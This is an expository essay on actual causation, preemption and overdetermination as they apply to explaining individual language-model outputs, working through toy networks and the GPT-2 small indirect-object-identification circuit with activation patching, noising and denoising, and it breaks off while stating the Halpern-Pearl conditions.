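# Actual causation, preemption and overdetermination in explaining individual model outputs

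## Background: a single forward pass as a causal model

Actual causation, or token causation, is the relation between a particular event and whatever brought it about, as when faulty brakes cause an accident. General causation, or type causation, concerns tendencies, such as the tendency of smoking to cause lung cancer. Despite that tendency, a particular smoker's cancer may have come from asbestos. Most recent accounts of actual causation start from what lawyers call the but-for test, which Halpern (2015) states in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*: A caused B if B would not have happened had A not happened.

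Language models raise both kinds of question. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, the prompt, and gives a score to every possible next word. Researchers who study its insides usually ask what matters for a task in general. They collect many similar prompts, disable some part of the network, and average the drop in performance. That average can't settle what caused a particular answer to a particular prompt. For example, if disabling a part lowers the right answer's score by 1 on average, it may lower the score by 2 on half the prompts and do nothing on the other half. We can't tell from the average which half a given prompt belongs to.

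Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place these questions on separate rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The second rung concerns whether changing A changes B, and the third concerns whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. The third rung is hard to reach in medicine because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run a network again on the same prompt and change one thing.

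Joshi and colleagues are more guarded, and hold that claims about single cases stay largely unverifiable without controlled data. Their caution applies most strongly when the supposed cause is a concept, such as the model's representation of harm, because someone must first establish which numbers inside the network represent that concept. When the supposed cause is a component that the researcher can identify directly, the second run is the counterfactual, and the difficulty is deciding what to conclude from it.

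### Structural causal models

The structural causal model is the standard tool for stating such questions exactly. In Halpern's account, exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. The equations run in one direction only. If the equation for X is X = U + Y, with U = 2 and Y = 3, then X is 5, but forcing X to be 9 does not change Y.

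A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables. When the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every other variable, and we can find these values by solving the equations in order. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. We then solve the equations again.

In a given model and context, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually occur and the outcome fails to occur under do(X = x′) for some other value x′. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that a cause is always a variable's having a certain value, never the variable itself. This is easy to forget when the variables are parts of a machine. "Head 9 caused the answer" is shorthand for "head 9's output having the value it did caused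 the answer".

A forward pass, the single run of a network from prompt to scores, fits the definition very well. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of work on model internals, point out that a network's computation graph is by definition its full causal graph. The prompt is the context. The activations, meaning the numbers that the network computes along the way, are the endogenous variables, and the trained weights sit inside the equations. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, a(0) = x is the input, each layer computes a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)) from the layer before it, and the output y is the last of these, a(L). Nothing in the chain is random, so each input has a single solution, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, accordingly leave probability out of their causal theory of networks altogether. (Deployed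 systems often pick the next word by a random draw. The draw would be one more exogenous variable, and taking "the answer" to be the highest-scoring word avoids it.)

The equations of a forward pass are known, whereas people who study accidents and famines must argue about what the equations are. We still have to choose the variables, which might be whole layers, parts of layers, or single neurons, and what counts as a cause can change with that choice. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that C may cause E in one model but not in a closely related one, and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model represents the case better.

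### The parts of a transformer, and one prompt

Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the current position's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the stream, and a final matrix converts it into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

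Since components add to the stream, their effects on the logits also nearly add up. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring the logit margin, which is the score of the correct next token minus the score of its rival. The margin splits into one share per component. This split is only approximate because normalization depends on the overall size of the stream, so removing one large contribution changes the scale of all the others.

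The most thoroughly studied example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this task. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits. In effect, it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Some heads detect the repeated "John". S-inhibition heads use that signal to make three name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads, which operate at the final position, put most of their attention on "Mary" and copy it into the output.

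The copying is quite general. When Wang and colleagues fed these three heads various names directly, the name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that lower the score of the name they attend to.

### Ablation and patching

The obvious way to test whether a name-mover head caused "Mary" is ablation, which means replacing the head's activation with something uninformative and checking how the output changes. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and suggest that later components may rely on the head's usual output as a roughly constant background, so zero is itself an unusual input to them. They instead replaced activations with their average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is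 who but keeps the information that a name belongs at that point in the sentence.

Activation patching takes the replacement from one other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that carry the language of the text. The replacement thus determines what the candidate cause is compared with. Philosophers have noticed that ordinary causal claims also depend on a contrast. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which Adam's hunger caused him to eat the apple rather than toss it aside, but did not cause him to eat the apple rather than the pear. Similarly, someone who asks what caused a model to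 output "Mary" is usually asking why it output "Mary" rather than "John".

Patching can either noise or denoise. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts an activation from a corrupted one to see what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and inserts a clean activation to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, and illustrate this with two hypothetical circuits. In the first, component C produces the answer only if A and B both carry the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the answer, but denoising only one of them does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted. In the second, C needs only one of the two, so denoising either A or B restores the answer, but noising only one of them does not break it. A researcher who only noises one component at a time will therefore find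 every part of the first circuit but miss both A and B in the second.

There is one more distinction to draw. When a researcher changes a head, later components read a changed stream and may respond. Let m be the margin, h the head's actual value, h′ the replacement, and D(h) whatever the later components compute when the head has value h. Then

- total effect = m(h, D(h)) − m(h′, D(h′))
- direct effect = m(h, D(h)) − m(h′, D(h))

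In the second line, the later components keep the values they had in the original run. Mueller and colleagues follow mediation analysis in using "indirect effect" for what is called the total effect here. To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues estimated direct effects with path patching, which sends the altered signal from a head to the logits either directly or through MLPs, but not through other heads. The total and direct effects are equal when no later component offsets or amplifies the head's effect. If a later component makes up for the head's lost contribution, the total effect can be zero even when the direct effect is large.

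### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers have long known that the but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same result.

In the first, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been. Let ST and BT stand for the throws, SH and BH for the hits, and BS for the shattering, each with value 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The equations are:

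- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise 0

In the context where both throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Under do(ST = 0), Suzy's rock does not hit, so Billy's does, and the bottle still shatters. Suzy's throw is therefore not a but-for cause, yet nearly everyone judges that it caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's throw did not. This is preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced.

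In the second version, the rocks strike together. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses this version to make the point about networks. It is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes are active and fewer than all of them would have been enough. One equation covers it, BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1, the form *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Guenther, 2022) gives such cases. Neither throw passes the but-for test, but Mueller finds it uncomfortable to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory set off much of the modern debate, declined to test theories on such cases. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that he declined because he thought people have no clear judgement about them.

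That single equation would also fit the first story if the hits are left out. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that a model with only the throws and the shattering cannot distinguish rocks that land together from rocks that land in turn. The asymmetry between Suzy and Billy appears only when SH and BH are added. The corresponding advice for a network is to record both what each component actually wrote and whether the answer stays the same without it.

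### Three small networks

Mueller suggested that researchers build toy models that deliberately include preemption and overdetermination, find methods that handle them, and only then turn to large models. Three networks that can be solved by hand are enough here. In each, the prompt is the IOI sentence, some heads add to the logit of "Mary", and the logit of "John" is fixed at a threshold. The margin is the sum of the heads' contributions minus the threshold, and the answer is "Mary" if the margin is zero or more.

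**Preemption.** Head P writes 3. A backup head Q reads P's output and a signal B, which the prompt sets to 1, and writes max(0, 3B − P). The threshold for the sum of the two outputs is 2. In the actual run, Q writes max(0, 3 − 3) = 0, the sum is 3, and the answer is "Mary". If a researcher sets P to any value p from 0 to 3, Q writes 3 − p, so the sum stays at 3 and the answer stays "Mary". The total effect of removing P (setting it to 0) is therefore 0. Its direct effect is 3, because removing P while holding Q at its original 0 lowers the sum from 3 to 0, which changes the answer to "John".

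The case is closest to early preemption, where the main process cuts off the backup before the effect occurs. (Billy's throw is a case of late preemption, because only the shattering itself stops his rock from breaking the bottle.) The case is also simpler than real models, although Wang and colleagues did find heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the name movers are removed.

In a case of overdetermination, two heads each write 3, neither reads the other's output, and the threshold is again 2. The sum is 6, which gives "Mary". Removing either head leaves a sum of 3, which still gives "Mary", but removing both changes the answer to "John".

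In the **Vote** example, eleven heads each write 1, for a sum of 11, and the threshold is 6. Removing one head lowers the sum to 10. The answer doesn't change until six heads are removed, no matter which six.

| Network | Sum | Margin | Sum with one head removed | Margin with one head removed | Answer then | Fewest heads to remove for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption (removing P) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Mary | 2 (P and Q) |
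| Overdetermination | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Mary | 2 |
| Vote | 11 | 5 | 10 | 4 | Mary | 6 |

By the but-for test, no single head in any of the three networks caused the answer "Mary", even though only the heads produced it.

### What counts as the outcome

The table also shows that whether a head is a but-for cause depends on how the outcome is defined, which is chosen before any experiment. Removing one of the eleven voting heads leaves the word "Mary" unchanged but lowers the margin from 5 to 4, so each head is a but-for cause of the exact margin but not of the word. The same is true of the two heads in the overdetermination network, where removing either one lowers the margin from 4 to 1.

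Heimersheim and Nanda warn that measures that only register whether the answer is right can make real contributors look unimportant, because none of them crosses the threshold alone. Such measures can also make one contributor among many look solely responsible because it was the one that crossed the threshold. If only six voters were working, each would be decisive, even though each would be writing the same thing as before.

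Probabilities fall in between. If "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates, a margin of 5 gives "Mary" a probability of about 99.3% and a margin of 4 gives about 98.2%, so removing one voter lowers the probability by roughly one percentage point. With only seven voters working, removing one takes the margin from 1 to 0 and the probability from 73% to 50%, although the head writes 1 in both cases.

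Mueller thinks that truly redundant causes may be uncommon in language models, since components that push the same way usually each add something measurable to the margin. But treating the exact margin as the outcome counts too many components as causes. Lewis rejected a similar treatment of the rock-throwing case, on which the bottle would have shattered slightly later without Suzy's throw, and this would have been a different shattering, so her throw passes the but-for test. He objected that this counts too many things as causes. A poison may kill more slowly on a full stomach, and eating dinner would then be a cause of the death. Likewise, almost any component that writes anything along the direction separating "Mary" from "John" is a but-for cause of the exact margin. In practice researchers discard small effects by setting a cutoff, but Mueller notes that this turns the graded result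 back into a list of causes and non-causes, and the problem with redundancy returns.

The other obstacle is the preemption network, where the margin is 1 with or without P, so a finer outcome would have to specify the route. Halpern and Pearl consider this for the bottle, giving BS three values: intact, shattered by Suzy's rock, and shattered by Billy's. Suzy's throw then passes the but-for test, since without it BS would have taken the third value. One could do the same with "Mary by way of P" and "Mary by way of Q". But this seems to build the answer into the description of the outcome, because labeling the routes requires already having decided which head produced the output. The other way to show P's contribution is to keep the original outcome and hold Q at 0 while removing P, but that requires a justification for holding Q at 0 when it would have written 3.

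## The interventionist view: test components singly, both ways and in groups

The but-for test found no cause in any of the three small networks, but it is a crude test that only removes one head at a time from a working network. Someone who thinks causation is counterfactual dependence can answer that the theory is sound and researchers need to choose better tests. They could instead alter a head's output, insert it into a run that gives the wrong answer, or remove several heads together.

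### From dependence to influence

As Mueller presents Lewis's 1973 theory, causal dependence between two events that actually happened amounts to the but-for test. Lewis also counted an event C as a cause of an event E when a chain of such dependences leads from C to E, so not every cause has to pass the test.

*Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) goes further by considering changes in how and when events happen, as well as whether they do. C influences E if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C would have led to a range of alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Suzy's throw is therefore much more of a cause than Billy's, even if removing it would have changed the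 shattering very little.

The definition also handles a case in which nothing interrupts the backup. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same time, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. They would have advanced even without the major's order. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

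Activation patching is closer to this idea than zero ablation, because it replaces one signal with another. Suppose a researcher patches one head in the overdetermination network with its activation from a prompt whose answer is "John", and the head then writes −3 instead of 3. The sum falls from 6 to 0 and the answer becomes "John". Each head now passes the but-for test that it failed when the replacement was 0. The definition leaves it to judgement whether −3 is a not-too-distant alteration of 3.

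The same patch doesn't change the word in the preemption network. If P writes −3, Q writes 6, and the sum is still 3. No other value of P would change the word either. Lewis discusses a case with this structure, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to act in a certain way and will take control of his brain if he is about to do anything else. Jones does what she wants without her help. His initial brain state surely caused his action, yet no change to that state would have changed the action. Lewis concedes that the initial state did not directly influence the action. He relies instead on a chain through an intermediate state, which combines Jones's brain state just after the neuroscientist has read it with her decision not to intervene.

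In the network, the intermediate state is the pair of outputs (P, Q), which is actually (3, 0). Removing P would change it to (0, 3), so P influences the pair. The pair influences the answer, because (0, 0) would have given "John". But while B = 1, no value of P produces (0, 0). The chain delivers the right verdict only by considering a state in which P is gone and Q is still silent, which is the comparison that defines the direct effect. (Chains also cause trouble elsewhere, since dependence does not always carry from one end to the other.)

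Taking the exact margin as the outcome doesn't help either. Raising P from 3 to 4 raises the margin by 1, and so does raising Q from 0 to 1, while lowering P doesn't change it. By this measure, the idle backup has at least as much influence as the head that produced the output. Jonathan Schaffer argues on other grounds that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, although Noordhof argues in *In defence of influence?* that important parts of his critique fail.

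### Why single ablations miss redundant causes

Mueller thinks that redundancy is rare in everyday life but common in neural networks. Every layer has many neurons working at once, and some are likely to have similar effects. Engineers can also prune a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance. In his main example, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. Either neuron alone brings the third close to its ceiling, and together they raise it only slightly more. Removing either one changes very little, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time may discard both.

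He recommends more varied data as one remedy. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms, another to political terms, and both feed a neuron that predicts country names. The first two look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but a broader set shows that they respond differently. More varied data therefore helps show what the neurons do in general, but it doesn't show which neuron produced the answer to a single prompt that contains both sorts of term.

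Mueller suggests that the components a search misses may not be random, in reply to the objection that missing a few out of so many is acceptable. If models encode some phenomena more redundantly than others, ablation will miss the same phenomena every time, and the resulting account of the model will be biased as well as incomplete. This is a conjecture, since he doesn't name such a phenomenon, but a researcher who relies only on single ablations couldn't detect such a bias.

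Mueller also considers the objection that networks are continuous, so a partial cause should show up as a partial effect. Influence, which comes in degrees, seems to support this. He answers that the difficulty remains in another form, because neurons that push a later neuron to similar values are still hard to detect one by one. How much this matters depends on how often responses level off. He acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

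Mueller nonetheless concludes that counterfactual theories are sufficient if researchers interpret them correctly, mainly because he finds the alternatives worse. Theories that reduce causation to regularity count mere correlations as causes. Theories on which a cause passes on a conserved quantity, such as energy, are hard to apply because it is unclear what a transformer conserves. Theories that define a cause as whatever shortens the description of its effect include variables that describe the effect without producing it. He adds that many of these theories exist because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in fields such as medicine, whereas they are easy to obtain in a network.

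That last point is a strong reason to use interventions as evidence, but a weaker reason to identify causation with counterfactual dependence. People with different theories of causation could agree on the result of every possible intervention on the preemption network and still disagree about whether P, Q or both caused "Mary".

Mueller also overstates what ablation can find in cases of preemption. He says that simple ablation discovers the main cause and misses only the backup, which the researcher can then find by removing the main cause and testing the remaining components (later called conditional co-ablation). This is true if the backup compensates only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups restored about 0.7 of the lost contribution, leaving about 0.3 detectable. In the small preemption network, however, Q compensates fully when P is removed, and removing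 Q changes nothing because Q was already writing 0. Simple ablation therefore misses both heads, so the researcher doesn't know which main cause to remove when looking for the backup.

### Both directions on the small networks

Mueller and Heimersheim and Nanda both recommend denoising as well as noising. To try this on the small networks, let the corrupted prompt contain three unrelated names, so that every head writes 0 and the signal B is also 0. Each corrupted run then has a sum of 0 and the answer "John". (If B stayed at 1, Q would write 3 in the corrupted run, the answer would still be "Mary", and there would be nothing to restore.)

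| Test | Preemption | Overdetermination | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise one head in the clean run | "Mary" for P and for Q | "Mary" | "Mary" (sum 10) |
| Denoise one head in the corrupted run | "Mary" for P, "John" for Q | "Mary" | "John" (sum 1) |
| Smallest group whose noising gives "John" | P and Q | Both heads | Any six |
| Smallest group whose denoising gives "Mary" | P | Either head | Any six |

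Denoising identifies both overdetermining heads, since either one brings the sum to 3. It also identifies P, which noising missed. It does not identify Q, because Q's clean activation is 0 and replacing a 0 with a 0 changes nothing. That seems right if the question is what caused this particular answer. To find the backup as well, one can noise P and test the remaining heads, and removing Q will then change the answer to "John". Two rounds of single-head tests are therefore enough to recover the whole preemption network.

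Mueller suggests going further and injecting high activations into components that were silent. Injecting 3 into Q during the corrupted run produces "Mary", but this shows only that Q can produce that answer. Billy's rock could also have broken the bottle, and nobody concludes that it did. If we count every component that can produce an answer as a cause, we will include many that contributed nothing to it.

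The vote is a harder case because neither noising nor denoising a single head changes the word. Changing the word takes six heads at once in either direction.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses differences between the results of noising and denoising to classify the connections in a network. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of a sender component to a receiver. Several senders form an AND gate if the receiver needs all of them, an OR gate if it needs only one, and an ADDER gate if each adds separately to the receiver.

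As in the two hypothetical circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda, noising recovers all the edges of AND gates but not of OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. Chen and colleagues add that both tests recover all the edges of ADDER gates. A researcher can therefore classify edges by running both searches and comparing the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates.

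Some search methods do partly recover an OR gate by noising. A greedy search tests edges in turn and permanently removes any that seem unimportant. Removing the first sender has no effect, but the other sender then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. Chen and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer transformer with two heads that each write 1. The receiver computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x) from their sum x, which gives 1 if either head is present. A greedy method found only one of the two heads, and which one depended on the search order. A method that learns which edges to keep also found only one, which depended on its starting values. A method that estimates effects from gradients found neither.

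On the small preemption network, a greedy search picks the right head only if it tests Q before P. If it tests Q first, it fixes Q at 0 without changing the answer, then finds that removing P changes the answer, and keeps P. If it tests P first, it removes P without changing the answer, because Q starts writing 3. It then keeps Q as the cause, even though Q was silent in the run being explained. On the vote, a greedy search discards the first five heads it tests and keeps the other six, so the heads it keeps also depend on the test order.

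Chen and colleagues found signs of the same arbitrariness in GPT-2 small. They ran each search method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which the resulting circuits differed. A circuit is the part of the network that a search keeps as responsible for a task. For the IOI task and circuits of 1,000 edges, two circuits from noising alone differed on more edges than two from the combined tests, by an average of about 22 edges for the greedy method, 90 for the method that learns which edges to keep, and 5 for the gradient method. They attribute this to arbitrary choices within OR gates, which is consistent with the gradient method varying least, since it finds no OR edges. Averaging may explain some of the gain for the method that learns which edges to keep, because its combined result is an average of two solutions, and averages tend to vary less anyway.

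They also tested whether the gates behave as defined. For each receiver, they removed one or two edges of a given gate, repeated this 30 times, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. With AND gates, removing two edges changed them about as much as removing one. With ADDER gates, removing two changed them much more. With OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. The OR result partly follows from the classification, since they had classified those edges as OR because noising did not pick them out. The AND and ADDER results are more informative because they had classified those edges by testing them one at a time.

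When they matched the greedy method's gates to the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads, nearly every OR gate joined edges from heads with the same role. For instance, several heads that help detect the repeated name feed one S-inhibition head through an OR gate. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. The outputs of the three name movers, however, combined in an ADDER. So GPT-2 small seems to contain something like overdetermination at intermediate steps, while at the output its main contributors add up, as Mueller expected. These findings describe a task as a whole, and an edge that is redundant on average may not be redundant on every prompt.

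The scheme has limits that matter for single outputs. Chen and colleagues assume for the analysis that the receiver connects directly to the output. They also assume that the noising and denoising circuits should contain equal numbers of edges, because otherwise some ADDER edges are misclassified. They acknowledge that the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than circuits from noising alone, so the gain is mostly theoretical. The small networks suggest two more limits. The scheme has no NOT gate, so it cannot represent P suppressing Q. A vote that needs six heads out of eleven is also neither an AND nor an OR, although it is an ADDER if the outcome is measured as the margin.

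### The interaction inside a patching score

Chen and colleagues sort edges into types. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure by how much the two tests disagree. Let m(r, h) be the logit margin when a head has its output from run h and everything that bypasses the head comes from run r, with later components free to respond. Four margins then give three quantities:

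- noising effect = m(clean, clean) − m(clean, corrupt)
- denoising effect = m(corrupt, clean) − m(corrupt, corrupt)
- interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The noising effect is the natural indirect effect from mediation analysis, and most patching studies report it as the component's importance. Rearranging the last line shows that it equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. So the usual score mixes the head's own effect with how much that effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

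To see when the interaction vanishes, let s move the head's output from its corrupted value to its clean value as s goes from 0 to 1, and let t do the same for everything that bypasses the head. Write g(s, t) for the margin. The noising effect is g(1, 1) − g(0, 1), and the denoising effect is g(1, 0) − g(0, 0). Their difference is the integral of ∂²g/∂s∂t over the unit square, which works out as

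interaction = δ_headᵀ H̄ δ_rest

where δ_head and δ_rest are the changes in the head's output and in the rest between the two prompts, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either the head or the rest is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the two changes have purely additive effects, as they do when the later layers act linearly in that region. Otherwise it can be larger the further apart the two prompts' activations are and the more sharply the later computation curves.

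In the preemption network, P has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 3, so its interaction is −3. In the overdetermination network, each head has an effect of 3 on the margin in both directions, so its interaction is 0. If the outcome is instead the word, scored 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "John", each head's noising effect is 0 and its denoising effect is 1, so its interaction is −1. A voting head has an interaction of 0 whether the outcome is the margin or the word, so an interaction of 0 does not rule out redundancy.

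Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed these quantities for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt containing three unrelated names. The table lists four heads, labeled by layer and number, with their mean effects in logits and their ranks among the 144.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
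| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Detecting the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |

Ablation does worse on head 9.6 than on the small preemption network. This head is one of the three that copy the right name into the output, yet removing it from a working model slightly improves the answer on average. A researcher who used only noising would list it among the most harmful heads in the model. So the claim that ablation finds the main cause and misses the backup can fail in a real model too.

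Denoising, in turn, misses components that noising finds. A signal to attend less to the repeated name does very little in a run where no name repeats, so head 8.6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising. Noising puts all nine heads that detect the repetition, or help to detect it, in its top 26, while denoising puts only one of them in its top 26. Each direction misses a different part of the same mechanism, which supports the interventionist's advice to use both.

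These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the magnitude of its mean. To explain one particular output, the researcher has to compute the four margins on that prompt. This takes little compute, because the two unpatched runs can be reused for every head and each head needs only two patched runs, for a total of 290 runs in GPT-2 small.

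The same arithmetic extends to groups. The cross-interaction of two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it on a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing the second MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374 and removing the third lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107. The extra 0.216 is a redundancy that tests of single layers would miss. Redundancy makes a cross-interaction positive, but it makes a single head's interaction with the rest of the network negative. P has an interaction of −3 and a cross-interaction with Q of 3, because P matters less while Q is there to replace it.

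A head's own score doesn't show which other heads it overlaps with. Four of the backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified behave much like name movers, and all four have negative interactions, as one would expect if they duplicated the name movers' work. But for three of them, removing the name movers changed each head's effect by at most 0.02. The direction of an effect can also depend on which other heads are present. Removing all the heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had been removed.

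Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the obvious ways to remove the interaction and report a clean effect for each head miss relevant heads. Reporting only denoising effects drops most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Choosing a corrupted prompt closer to the original, by swapping key tokens for similar ones, greatly shrinks the interactions, but then none of the circuit's four induction heads (the group that includes head 5.5) ranks in the top 26 by noising effect. They therefore recommend treating the interaction as a diagnostic, as some epidemiologists do. A large value indicates that a head's importance depends on the state of the other components and that a ranking of single heads may miss part of the mechanism, but it does not explain the dependence. They could interpret the values on the IOI task because Wang and colleagues had already removed heads in groups and worked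 out their roles.

### The cost of testing groups

Only a search through all combinations is guaranteed to find every redundant set. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, which a researcher could test on one prompt. But they form about 11 billion groups of six, the size needed for a vote like the one in the small network, and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of all sizes. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and dividing its heads and layers into neurons would create vastly more combinations. Chen and colleagues say that testing combinations turns circuit discovery into "an NP problem", presumably meaning that the work grows exponentially. Searching along whole paths doesn't avoid this growth. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* that the computation needed to ablate paths rises exponentially with their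 length.

Mueller proposes greedy search as a compromise, but if no first step makes a visible difference, the result depends on the order of testing. Interaction scores may help choose which groups to test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest first grouping components by function, which would greatly reduce the number of combinations, though they can't yet automate this.

Even an exhaustive search may not single out one cause. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found many that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. In the vote network, all 462 groups of six heads pass the group test equally well. In the preemption network, the only group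 whose removal changes the answer is P together with Q. This result doesn't distinguish the head that wrote 3 from the one that wrote 0, so a researcher has to go back to the values in the original run.

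## The Halpern–Pearl view: dependence with other variables held fixed

Computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way to distinguish P, which produced the answer "Mary", from its inactive backup Q. They still base causation on counterfactual dependence, but an effect need not depend on its cause in the actual circumstances. It must depend on the cause under some contingency, in which certain other variables are held at chosen values while the candidate cause changes.

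The 2005 version of *Causes and Explanations* illustrates this with two fires advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns the house down, and fire B would otherwise have done so a little later. Under the contingency that firefighters reach the house between the two arrival times, the house would have survived without fire A. But the house also depends on fire B under the contingency that nobody lit fire A, so a theory of this kind has to restrict the contingencies. Halpern and Pearl's rough rule is that a contingency must not interfere with the process that actually brought about the effect. On this view, Q's response to the removal of P is a side effect that hides what P was doing, and holding Q fixed reveals it.

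### Active routes

Philosophers were working on the same idea. Hitchcock (2001) discusses a trainee assassin in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. The trainee shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. If the trainee had not shot, the supervisor would have, and the victim would still have died. But holding fixed that the supervisor does not shoot, the victim would have lived if the trainee had not shot. Hitchcock takes this second counterfactual to reveal an active route from the trainee's shot to the death.

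Lewis's chains of dependence give the same result, but only if we imagine the trainee's bullet vanishing in mid-air. They also produce implausible causes. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, so the chain makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. Hitchcock's account finds no active route from the boulder to the survival.

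As Halpern restates the test, we pick one path from the candidate to the outcome, hold every variable off that path at its actual value, and apply the but-for test. For P, the path runs straight to the answer and Q is held at 0. Because the test uses only one path, it can miss a but-for cause. Suppose an early head feeds two later heads, either of which is enough for the answer. Removing the early head turns both off and changes the answer, so it is a but-for cause. But whichever path we pick, the later head on the other path is held active, so the answer doesn't change and the test doesn't count the early head as a cause. Hitchcock also considered a looser variant in which the off-path variables may move within a "redundancy range", roughly the values that leave the path unchanged while the cause keeps its actual value. This variant handles the case, but Halpern thinks it brings other problems.

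### The three conditions and how they changed

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions are relative to a model and a context. A set of variables X with actual values x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. **Factuality.** X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
2. **Dependence under a contingency.** For some set W of other variables, some values w and some alternative values x′, the outcome fails under do(X = x′, W = w).
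3. **Minimality.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The minimality condition excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

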